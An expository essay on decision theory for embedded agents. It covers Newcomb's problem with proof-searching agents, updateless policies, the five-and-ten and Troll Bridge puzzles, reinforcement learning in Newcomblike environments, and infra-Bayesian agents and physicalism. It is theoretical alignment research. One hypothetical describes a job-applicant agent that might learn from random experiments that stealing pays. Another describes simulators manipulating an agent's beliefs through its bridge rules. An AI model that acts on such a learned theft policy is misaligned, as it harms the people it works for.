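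*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* studies Newcomb's problem when the agent and the predictor, Omega, both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA's theorems are true. The agent goes through the payoffs $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in that order, looking for a proof that one of its actions leads to each payoff. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. Omega fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box.

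In the successful case, the agent uses ZFC with a limit on the length of proofs, and Omega uses PA without a limit. ZFC proves that if PA proves the agent takes one box, then the agent takes one box. The agent's search is finite, so every step of it can be checked in PA, and if the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and Omega fills it.

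In a model by Vladimir Slepnev, exchanging the two proof systems makes the agent fail. Omega now uses ZFC with a limit, and the agent uses PA without one. The agent can follow Omega's finite search to the end, so it can prove what is in the box. If that box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both either way. Omega has a short proof of this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

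The result depends on the agent's axioms as well as its computing power. In the successful case, the agent can prove that Omega's prediction matches its choice. In the other case, its axioms are too weak to show that Omega's reasoning is reliable. A comment on the model suggests that taking both boxes may then be right, given what the agent knows, though it is still troubling that the agent proves taking one box would pay nothing.

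### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

An updateless agent avoids the error by choosing its whole policy in advance. In this problem, a policy gives the agent's choice for each answer that Q might produce.

| Policy | Predictions that would be correct | Payoff if Q is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever Q outputs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both whatever Q outputs | Both | $1,000 |
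| Do what Q predicts | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of what Q predicts | Neither | Q can't be correct |

The first policy is best. *Embedded Agency* observes that a predictor can control an agent that follows its predictions, by choosing which consistent prediction to reveal. But the agent chooses how it responds to each prediction, and can choose responses that leave the predictor no harmful option.

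Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that would have seemed best before the agent made any observations. This can mean accepting a loss in the situation the agent actually faces. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is high. Alice loses nothing if he is sure it is low, 25 cents if he says 50 per cent, and $1 if he is sure it is high. If she draws a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents per game.

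The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to a similar sacrifice in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The player can see whether the million is there, and taking both boxes is certain to pay $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz considers taking both the rational choice, although he agrees that most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one box leave with a million. He disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's view that this difference in winnings shows who is rational. A TRL agent that has run Q is in the same position as a player who can see into the box.

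Updatelessness also depends on the agent's beliefs before it starts computing. *Embedded Agency* notes that an earlier self can choose a good policy only if it foresees every possible situation, but a limited agent will think of new possibilities later. The problem is worse for computations, because an agent that hasn't analysed Q may not know whether Q responds to its policy. Kosoy joked about a predictor whose only line of code always returns "defect", with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. An agent that trusted this comment and cooperated would get a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Kosoy doubts that the agent-simulates-predictor problem is a fair test when the predictor is very weak.

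Demski described a related trade-off for an agent that uses logical induction. If the agent thinks for a long time before settling on a policy, it will have better beliefs but may have already computed the prediction. If it settles early, it can stay predictable, but its beliefs may be too poor for it to find a good policy. He suggested that an agent could practise on smaller problems and learn when to decide early enough for the predictor to see its decision.

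Kosoy proposed a way for a TRL agent to do this in repeated play, with Newcomb's problem recast as a Prisoner's Dilemma. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate it. This succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to simulate, in which case the predictor may defect. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. With the payoffs used here, this guarantees the agent 3 per round.

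The agent could also learn exactly how the predictor's answer depends on the agent's state. But that hypothesis doesn't specify the state, so it guarantees only 1 and doesn't change what the agent does. Kosoy argues, without proof, that the agent will converge to cooperation if the predictor can't be exploited. She assumes a prior under which running a program can have side effects in the world. This assumption brings back the risk that the agent will be too cautious to use its envelope.

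An agent that expects to meet such predictors has a reason to make itself updateless beforehand. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic results on when expected utility maximisers keep their properties over time, for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

Functional and updateless decision theory both compare what would happen if the agent's program gave different outputs. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so all but one of these cases contradict the code. Philosophers call these impossible cases counterpossibles, and researchers in agent foundations usually call them logical counterfactuals. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses one approach that uses graphs and another that uses proofs.

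The five-and-ten problem shows how the proof approach can fail. An agent can take $5 or $10, cares only about money, and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10.

In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument in *Embedded Agency* uses Löb's theorem, as the earlier argument about two FairBots did.

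1. Suppose PA can prove P. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets it. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take $10.
3. So if PA can prove P, then P is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, because it follows from the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

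The agent has made no logical mistake. It rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because it rejects the $10. It never tries taking the $10, and so never learns that doing so pays more.

Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple case, because there is a very short proof that taking $10 pays $10. But if the environment is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter. Making the agent only 95 per cent sure of its situation does not help much either, because the same argument can apply within that 95 per cent.

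Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, so the agent could learn from such experiments that stealing is worthwhile. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

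### Troll Bridge

Another remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. A consistent agent can then never prove in advance that it will avoid an action, which blocks the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats this rule and other proposals.

An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. Let R be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

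1. Suppose PA proves R and the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for the same crossing, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if PA can prove R, then R is true.
5. PA can carry out this argument too. By Löb's theorem, it proves R, and the agent stays where it is.

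An agent that relies only on proofs has some reason not to cross the bridge, because it can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But it is oddly certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A similar argument applies to a probabilistic agent that follows the chicken rule, even though an agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh a small risk. Here the rule tells the agent to take any action to which it has assigned probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent again becomes certain of the bad outcome, so it refuses to cross even if the explosion carried a penalty of only 0.000001. *Troll Bridge* also reports, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor that sometimes explores might cross safely many times, then discover the argument and stop.

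A commenter argues that the agent is wise to stay, because if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares this to chess, where a player should work out what follows from a move without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, they might avoid a good move just because they have never considered it sane.

An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't have this problem. It may fail to cross if the troll punishes its experiments, but it will keep crossing if it starts with a high enough estimate of the reward. A TRL agent without built-in logic should behave similarly. But if it learns to trust a proof checker on its envelope, it may find the same argument. As with FairBot, to show this for an agent with a deadline, we would need a version of the argument for short proofs.

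*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the mathematical background to the Troll Bridge puzzle. The puzzle was designed as a counterexample to the conjecture that agents could recognise misleading counterfactuals by the length of their proofs.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor (2020) argues that no theory of logically impossible cases can fully succeed, because reasoning about such a case eventually reaches the contradiction in it. She imagines a robot that reads its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A always outputs X in that situation. If the robot still believes it could have taken action Y, it seems to need a world in which A outputs Y, but no such world exists.

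One of her alternatives is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know its own action, so it can ask what follows if it takes X or Y. Once it knows that it took X, the question about Y has no useful answer. The drawback is that the answers depend on what the reasoner already knows, so a faster computer that knows the robot will take X can't use them to judge whether the robot chose well. The misleading proofs of the five-and-ten problem also remain possible.

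Taylor prefers to let the source code depend on the policy. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been something other than A, and it would have read that other code. The alternative world is consistent, but its past may also differ from the real world's, since the programmers must have written a different program. A proof that A outputs X then has no bearing on what would follow from Y, because the robot would not be running A.

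A critic in the comments imagines an agent that has repeatedly learned to go left for a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world whose programmers built an agent that goes right despite this experience. That world might be so different that going right usually gives a reward of 100. The agent could then go right in the real world and get 5. Taylor replies that it would be stranger still for an agent that really maximises reward to go right, but she agrees that her theory isn't worked out. Adding a special case to A that changes only that output would keep the rest of the world similar, but she notes that a troll could punish agents with such crude special cases.

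### Does logical causality exist?

A sceptic can explain the twins' matching choices without logical causality. Someone copied a program onto two machines, and that physical event caused both choices. The correlation is then like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion example, where a common cause produces both and changing one does not change the other.

The common cause explains why both machines run the same program, but knowing it doesn't remove all uncertainty about their shared output. In an ordinary causal graph, once someone knows the common causes of two events, learning about one gives no further information about the other. Suppose an observer has read the twins' code and knows their inputs, but has no time to run the code, and gives each twin a probability of 1/2 of cooperating. If the observer then sees one twin cooperate, the probability for the other rises to 1. An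 observer with unlimited computation would have known both choices from the code and inputs, but a limited observer's graph needs a node for the program's output to represent this dependence.

This justifies using the node for prediction, which a causal decision theorist can accept, but it doesn't settle whether a twin should choose as though it were setting the node's value. The main argument for doing so is that twins that reason this way earn more than those that don't. Schwarz's objection applies here too, because he denies that the better payoff shows which choice is rational.

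Another form of scepticism concerns agency itself. The 2018 paper *Causality in Physics and Effective Theories of Agency* treats agents as an effective description, one that is useful at a certain scale but is not part of the fundamental laws. Temperature, for example, describes a gas well, although no single molecule has a temperature. If choices are like this, the fundamental laws contain no interventions of either kind. A causal graph with a free choice and a graph with a node for a program's output are both simplified models, which can be judged by how well they serve the agent that uses them.

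That would make logical causality no more suspect than the interventions of causal decision theory, but would not supply the missing rule for impossible cases. *Embedded Agency* considers the possibility that agents invent counterfactuals, but argues that this would not solve the main puzzle. People offered $5 or $10 reliably take the $10, even when they know in advance that they will, and no one has yet given a general account of how they do it.

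## Learning when the environment predicts the agent's policy

The players in the previous section knew how their predictors worked, but a reinforcement learner usually has to find this out. If it plays Newcomb's problem a thousand times, it sees only which boxes it took and what they contained. Learning theorists study what such an agent ends up doing.

An environment is policy-dependent if its behaviour depends on the agent's policy and not just on the actions the agent takes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Suppose one car drives carefully or aggressively on days chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. This experiment would probably favour careful driving, which prevents accidents but makes journeys somewhat longer. But if thousands of cars always drive carefully,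 other drivers will learn to cut in front of them, and journeys will take much longer than they did in the experiment.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that can simulate the agent. One of them gives a reward of 1 when the agent acts as it would have acted if all its earlier rewards had been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent that works out this rule and starts ignoring its rewards may still get −1, because with rewards of 0 it would have had no evidence for the rule and might have acted differently.

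### Predicting the action or the policy

Suppose Omega predicts each action with a fixed accuracy of 99 per cent, and the agent can't randomise in a way Omega doesn't foresee. Taking one box then pays $990,000 on average, and taking both pays $11,000. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learner that compares the two averages will take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the standard learning algorithm SARSA also settled on the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

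Bell and colleagues study a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. They consider this more realistic for AI systems, because someone with the source code may be able to work out each action's probability without knowing which one the system will pick. Their model, a Newcomblike decision process, is a Markov decision process in which rewards and the next state can also depend on the policy.

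In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 or 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, Omega fills the box with probability p. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both pays 5 more than taking one.

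A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it starts with p = 0.9. Its estimates approach 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it takes both more often. At p = 0.5 the estimates are 5 and 10, so it continues to shift toward taking both. It ends up always taking both boxes, and its average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.

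A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can only converge to a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually picks the actions with the highest estimated rewards and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the condition on estimates if they keep exploring, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

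An agent that stops exploring might keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both would yield 5 more. Bell and colleagues show that without endless exploration, only the actions the agent takes need to have equal expected rewards.

The theorem also covers an agent that plays against an opponent with the same policy but separate random choices. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, if both cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 1 + 4p. Defecting is better for every p, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, although always cooperating would earn each agent 3 instead of 1.

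### Learners that never settle

Some learners don't converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The traveller gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If Death knows only the traveller's probabilities, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, which gives an expected reward of 5. This is also the only ratifiable policy.

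An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small fraction of rounds when it explores. It never gives both cities equal probability, so it can't converge to this policy. If it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there, the estimate for Damascus falls, and the learner switches to Aleppo. Even if the learner visits each city half the time overall, Death can predict its choice in almost every round. A learner that picks its favourite city with probability 0.98 earns about 0.4 per round.

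Softmax learners can do better, because they choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimates of each action's value. In simulations of a version where dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, but only if they reduced the randomness of their choices slowly enough.

But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often. A softmax learner close to this policy tends to drift away from it, and they proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They conjecture the same for rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the learner's own policy, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and their simulations support this.

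Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could in principle avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would learn that reward rises with p.

### One environment for each prediction

Infra-Bayesian agents choose whole policies, but their hypotheses consist of ordinary environments, which respond only to actions. A hypothesis therefore can't directly represent that Omega will predict whatever the agent does. Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Kosoy describe a way around this in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

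1. For each prediction that Omega might make, write an environment with that prediction built in.
2. Add a rule that if the agent contradicts the built-in prediction, it enters a state of unlimited reward, which they call Nirvana.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these environments.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box, without Nirvana** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
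| **Both boxes, without Nirvana** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **One box, with Nirvana** | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| **Both boxes, with Nirvana** | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the agent takes both boxes, as the TRL agent did in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. With Nirvana, a wrong prediction is never the worst case, so Murphy has to pick the environment whose prediction matches the agent's policy. Taking one box then guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both guarantees $1,000.

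The agent never receives the unlimited reward, because the predictor is never wrong. Kosoy told AXRP that she introduced this reward as an ad hoc solution and later found that she could replace it with an empty set of outcomes, which her theory already uses for impossible events.

The device works only if policies are deterministic. Suppose the agent flips a coin to decide whether to take one box or both. It then contradicts the prediction in either environment with probability 1/2, so its expected reward is infinite in both. To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy treat any source of randomness as part of the environment. The agent decides whether to use a coin, and the hypothesis specifies whether Omega can predict how it lands.

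A TRL agent that runs Omega's program Q before choosing can cause a similar problem. If it always does the opposite of what Q outputs, every output is wrong, and the agent again expects unlimited reward. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in Appel and Kosoy's series, excludes such hypotheses by requiring that, for every policy, Murphy can avoid Nirvana. A usable hypothesis about Q would therefore also have to specify what Q outputs for agents that try to contradict it.

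### Learning that Omega predicts correctly

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about repeated Newcomb's problem. Under the first, Omega always predicts correctly, so the agent can guarantee itself $1,000,000 per round by taking one box. Under the second, the second box may be empty or full, so the agent can guarantee itself only $1,000 per round, by taking both. An agent that starts with the more promising hypothesis, as Kosoy's IUCB algorithm does, takes one box. If that box is empty, the agent rules out the first hypothesis and switches to taking both boxes, having lost only $1,000. If the box is full every time, the agent keeps taking one box. If someone were filling the box regardless of the agent's policy, the agent would therefore give up $1,000 per round without finding out.

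Kosoy told AXRP that when any finite problem of this kind is repeated, an infra-Bayesian agent's reward converges to that of the best policy chosen in advance, provided the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis and the problem meets a condition called pseudocausality. She later wrote that this convergence is provable, but that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a standard for agents to meet and not yet a concrete algorithm. At the time, no one had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the general class of environments needed to represent problems with predictors.

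The theory also limits how far ahead Omega can predict. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* allows an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It excludes an Omega that requires the agent to take one box forever, because what happens now would then depend on the agent's policy in the distant future. The proof that an optimal policy exists depends on this restriction.

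*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In its version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and the other holds either $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is a, taking only the second box has an expected value of 10a dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 11 − 10a. The agent correctly took one box when a was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

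However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and its initial beliefs included how the prediction depends on its policy. The experiment therefore shows that the program can calculate the best policy, but not that an agent can learn from experience that something is predicting it.

### Predictions that the agent can't prove wrong

Nirvana affects Murphy's choice only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. Pseudocausality makes this precise by requiring that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. Formally, if a hypothesis allows a probability distribution over histories when the agent follows policy π, it must allow the same distribution for any other policy that takes the same actions as π in every history that has positive probability under that distribution.

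The environment that rewards an agent for ignoring its rewards fails this test. The agent's reward depends on what it would do if all the rewards after its earlier actions had been 0, but that history never occurs because the environment gives 1 or −1 after every action.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the second box is full before choosing, so a policy specifies a choice for each case. In the full-box version, Omega fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The empty-box version instead uses Omega's prediction of whether the agent would do so on seeing it empty. The table gives the actual payoff with a perfect predictor and the payoff the agent can guarantee using Nirvana.

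| If full / if empty | Full-box version: actual | Full-box version: guaranteed | Empty-box version: actual | Empty-box version: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One / one** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **One / both** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Both / one** | $0 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Both / both** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the full-box version, suppose the agent would take one box if it saw a full box and both if it saw an empty one. Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega predicts that the agent would always take both. The box is then empty and the agent takes both, as predicted. Omega was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. This policy therefore guarantees no more than always taking both, and the agent has no reason to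 prefer it.

The empty-box version works. If the agent would take only one box on seeing it empty, Omega can't show the agent an empty box without making a wrong prediction. The best policy is to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000.

Strictly speaking, the empty-box version isn't pseudocausal either. When the box is full, an agent that always takes both boxes acts the same as one following the best policy, so a pseudocausal hypothesis would have to allow it to find the box full. But this extra possibility is better for the agent than an empty box, so Murphy never chooses it and the agent's guaranteed payoff stays at $1,000. Kosoy calls such problems effectively pseudocausal.

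### A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes

The full-box version is fixed if Omega has a small error rate, such as a 0.01 probability of doing the opposite of what its prediction requires. If Murphy again builds in the prediction that the agent would always take both boxes, there is a 1 per cent chance that the box is full, in which case the agent would take one box and reach Nirvana. Murphy therefore has to build in the correct prediction. Taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty then guarantees 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, while always taking both guarantees $11,000.

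The reward in Nirvana has to be infinite for this to work at every error rate. A finite reward would have to be at least about $99 million at an error rate of 1 per cent, or about $1 trillion at one in a million, to stop Murphy from preferring the wrong prediction. Appel and Kosoy also consider a reward of 1, the normal maximum, in every later step. This simplifies the mathematics and fits better with learning theory, but it doesn't work for predictions that the agent could prove wrong only with tiny probability or in the distant future.

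If Omega never makes mistakes, the agent can add randomness to its own actions. Filan asked on AXRP how this would help an agent that never sees a full box. Kosoy explained that Omega predicts the action the agent intends, a biased coin occasionally reverses that action, and Omega fills the box according to the resulting action. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent intends to take both boxes, the coin sometimes makes Omega fill the box anyway, and the agent's intention then proves the prediction wrong.

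Another solution gives impossible situations an infinitely small probability, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy calls both solutions "a little hacky", but notes that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000 only if Omega predicts the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gets $499,950 on average, and one that would refuse gets nothing.

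Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs money, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. A value-based learner that treats each round separately also refuses, because it always loses $100 after paying and nothing after refusing.

The problem is pseudocausal because heads has probability 1/2, so if Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would refuse, the agent has an even chance of proving it wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore plans to pay. It still pays after seeing heads, because its update rule keeps track of the expected reward if the coin had landed tails.

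A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), a summary of the theory, suggested that the procedure for Newcomb's problem seemed equivalent to evidential decision theory. The two agree on that problem but differ on counterfactual mugging.

A small error rate makes little difference here. If Omega's prediction is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a policy of paying is worth $494,950 and a policy of refusing $5,000. Paying remains better as long as Omega's accuracy is above 50.005 per cent, just above chance.

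In a logical version, Omega uses a digit of a long calculation instead of a coin. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that TRL handles this version "in a rather elegant way", but did not explain how. If the agent only left the digit open, Murphy would always choose the digit that makes Omega ask for money. Paying would then have a worst case of −$100 and refusing a worst case of $0, so the agent would refuse. To pay, the agent would also need to have learned that such digits come out each way about half the time, which it could do by computing other digits on its envelope.

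### Is failure unavoidable?

In an online discussion, a critic objected that the Nirvana device is artificial, because a theorist who assigns infinite reward to certain cases so that the agent ignores them could simply have excluded those cases. The critic thought the failure in transparent Newcomb showed that the device produces only the results the theorist builds into it.

Kosoy replied that the main issue is learning. Causal and evidential decision theory assume that the agent already knows how the world works, whereas she wants to know which agents converge to the best reward in repeated games. Ordinary learners do so in the original Newcomb's problem but not in every problem with a predictor. Infra-Bayesian agents do so whenever the problem is pseudocausal.

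Kosoy leans towards not expecting agents to succeed in other problems, where the best policy may require an agent to keep acting on a hypothesis after seeing something that the hypothesis rules out. A learner has to switch to its other hypotheses at that point. She therefore proposes pseudocausality as part of the standard for a fair decision problem. Any theory needs some such standard, because a problem could reward agents just for choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. The critic still expected learning agents to solve problems that are not pseudocausal, and Kosoy answered that there is "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there".

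Repeated transparent Newcomb can't by itself establish such a theorem. Suppose the agent picks one of the four policies in the table at the start of each round, and Omega bases its prediction on that choice. The agent can then run Exp3 on these policies, as in the section on incomplete hypotheses, and in the full-box version its average reward approaches $1,000,000. Kosoy thinks this blind trial and error misses the point because it doesn't use regularities in the world. It also quickly becomes impractical, since a round with 20 possible observations and two actions has more than a million policies, but this only makes learning slow, not impossible.

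Another example is closer to Kosoy's argument, though it isn't hers. In every round, an agent sees a light and presses button A or B. In the first environment, the light is always green, and the agent gets a reward of 1 per round if it would always press A had the light always been red, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the light is always red, and pressing B gives a reward of 1 while pressing A gives 0. An agent that would ever press B after seeing only red gets nothing in the first environment, and an agent that would always press A after seeing only red gets nothing in the second. Choosing between these plans at random still loses at least half the reward in one of the environments. This isn't a trap of the kind described earlier, because no single action does lasting damage.

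However, the theory already excludes the first environment, because it depends on the agent's behaviour in the unlimited future. If Omega considers only the first 100 red rounds, the agent can press A for those rounds and then switch to B. It does perfectly in the first environment and loses only 100 rewards in the second, which hardly matters in the long run. If the agent doesn't know how many rounds Omega considers, no fixed number of A presses is enough. But a class of environments with no upper limit on difficulty can be unlearnable even without a predictor, as when passwords can be any length.

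A theorem supporting Kosoy's view would have to cover predictors with limited foresight and specify when they read the agent's policy. It would have to show that every learner, not just an infra-Bayesian one, falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount in at least one environment, however much weight it gives to the long run, and that this loss comes from the failure of pseudocausality rather than from traps or an unlimited class of hypotheses. Kosoy has not stated or proved such a theorem, and she acknowledges that a weaker condition than pseudocausality might be enough. She later noted that her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism requires a different fairness condition, and that an agent based on it would take one box in the repeated full-box version.

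## Beliefs about which computations the physical world runs

The agents described so far have hypotheses about their own actions and observations. Physics describes particles and fields, and gives no agent a special place. To use a physical theory, these agents would need bridge rules, which translate the state of the world into the pixels an agent's camera records, and the agent's choices into movements. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes an agent that needs no bridge rules. It has a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs, and it locates itself in that world by working out which inputs the world runs its source code on.

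Bridge rules make hypotheses longer, so an agent with a simplicity prior needs more evidence to learn those hypotheses. Bridge rules also distort what counts as simple, as Kosoy explained in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel turns black. For an agent that describes the world in pixels, the hypothesis "physics changes when every pixel is black" is barely longer than ordinary physics, so the agent takes it seriously. In terms of particles, a black image on one camera is a complicated event, so a law that depended on it would be very long.

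Bridge rules also leave the agent open to manipulation. Suppose beings in another universe simulate the agent and write its observations into a few particles that are easy to describe. If this makes the bridge rules 100 bits shorter, a simplicity prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2^100. The simulators can then mislead the agent about what will happen next. Kosoy and Appel argue that such hypotheses lose their overwhelming advantage if no hypothesis needs bridge rules, but they don't claim that the attack becomes impossible.

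### Programs and physics in one belief

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs and define Γ as the set of possible tables of their outputs. Each table is like the table y in the earlier reconstruction of TRL, but without running times. Programs that never stop also get an entry, which is harmless because the agent never sees evidence about it.

Φ is the set of possible physical states, each of which can be a complete history of the universe. Every hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tennis balls.

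A hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a table in Γ and x is a state in Φ. For example, if a screen shows the output of program P, Θ allows only pairs in which the number on the screen is P's entry in the table. Θ is closed and convex, like the incomplete hypotheses described earlier. It also contains contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total can be less than 1. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

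Kosoy tests whether the world runs P by asking whether the physical state would change if P's output were different. If the state would be the same whatever P outputs, nothing in the world depends on P. If a different output would always produce a different state, the world is running P.

In the smallest example, P outputs 0 or 1 and the physical world consists of one lamp. The table gives illustrative figures for three such worlds.

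| World | Chance of a lit lamp if P outputs 0 | Chance of a lit lamp if P outputs 1 | Overlap | Lowest probability that the world runs P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The lamp is always dark** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **The lamp shows P's output** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **The lamp shows it unreliably** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The overlap is the probability that the two distributions have in common. In the last world, it is 0.2 for a lit lamp plus 0.1 for a dark one. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent leaves P's output completely open, the highest probability that the world is not running P equals the overlap.

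### The bridge transform

The bridge transform extends this comparison to any number of programs. It turns a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x). The new variable α is the set of tables consistent with the facts about computations recorded in the physical state. If every table in α gives P the same output, the world is running P.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory, uses multiplication as an example. If every table in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world has computed 7 × 9. If one table gives 16 and another gives 42, the world has not computed it, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. α can also record partial facts. If a lamp lights up exactly when two one-bit programs have the same output, a lit lamp means that both programs output 0 or both output 1.

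In symbols, the bridge transform Br(Θ) contains a contribution θ over triples if it meets two conditions:

1. y ∈ α for every triple with θ(y, α, x) > 0.
2. pr(χ(s∗θ)) ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ.

In the second condition, s∗ replaces the table y in each triple with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes every triple whose new table is not in α, and pr removes α from the remaining triples. The condition requires that replacing tables in α with other tables in α never produces a belief that Θ excludes.

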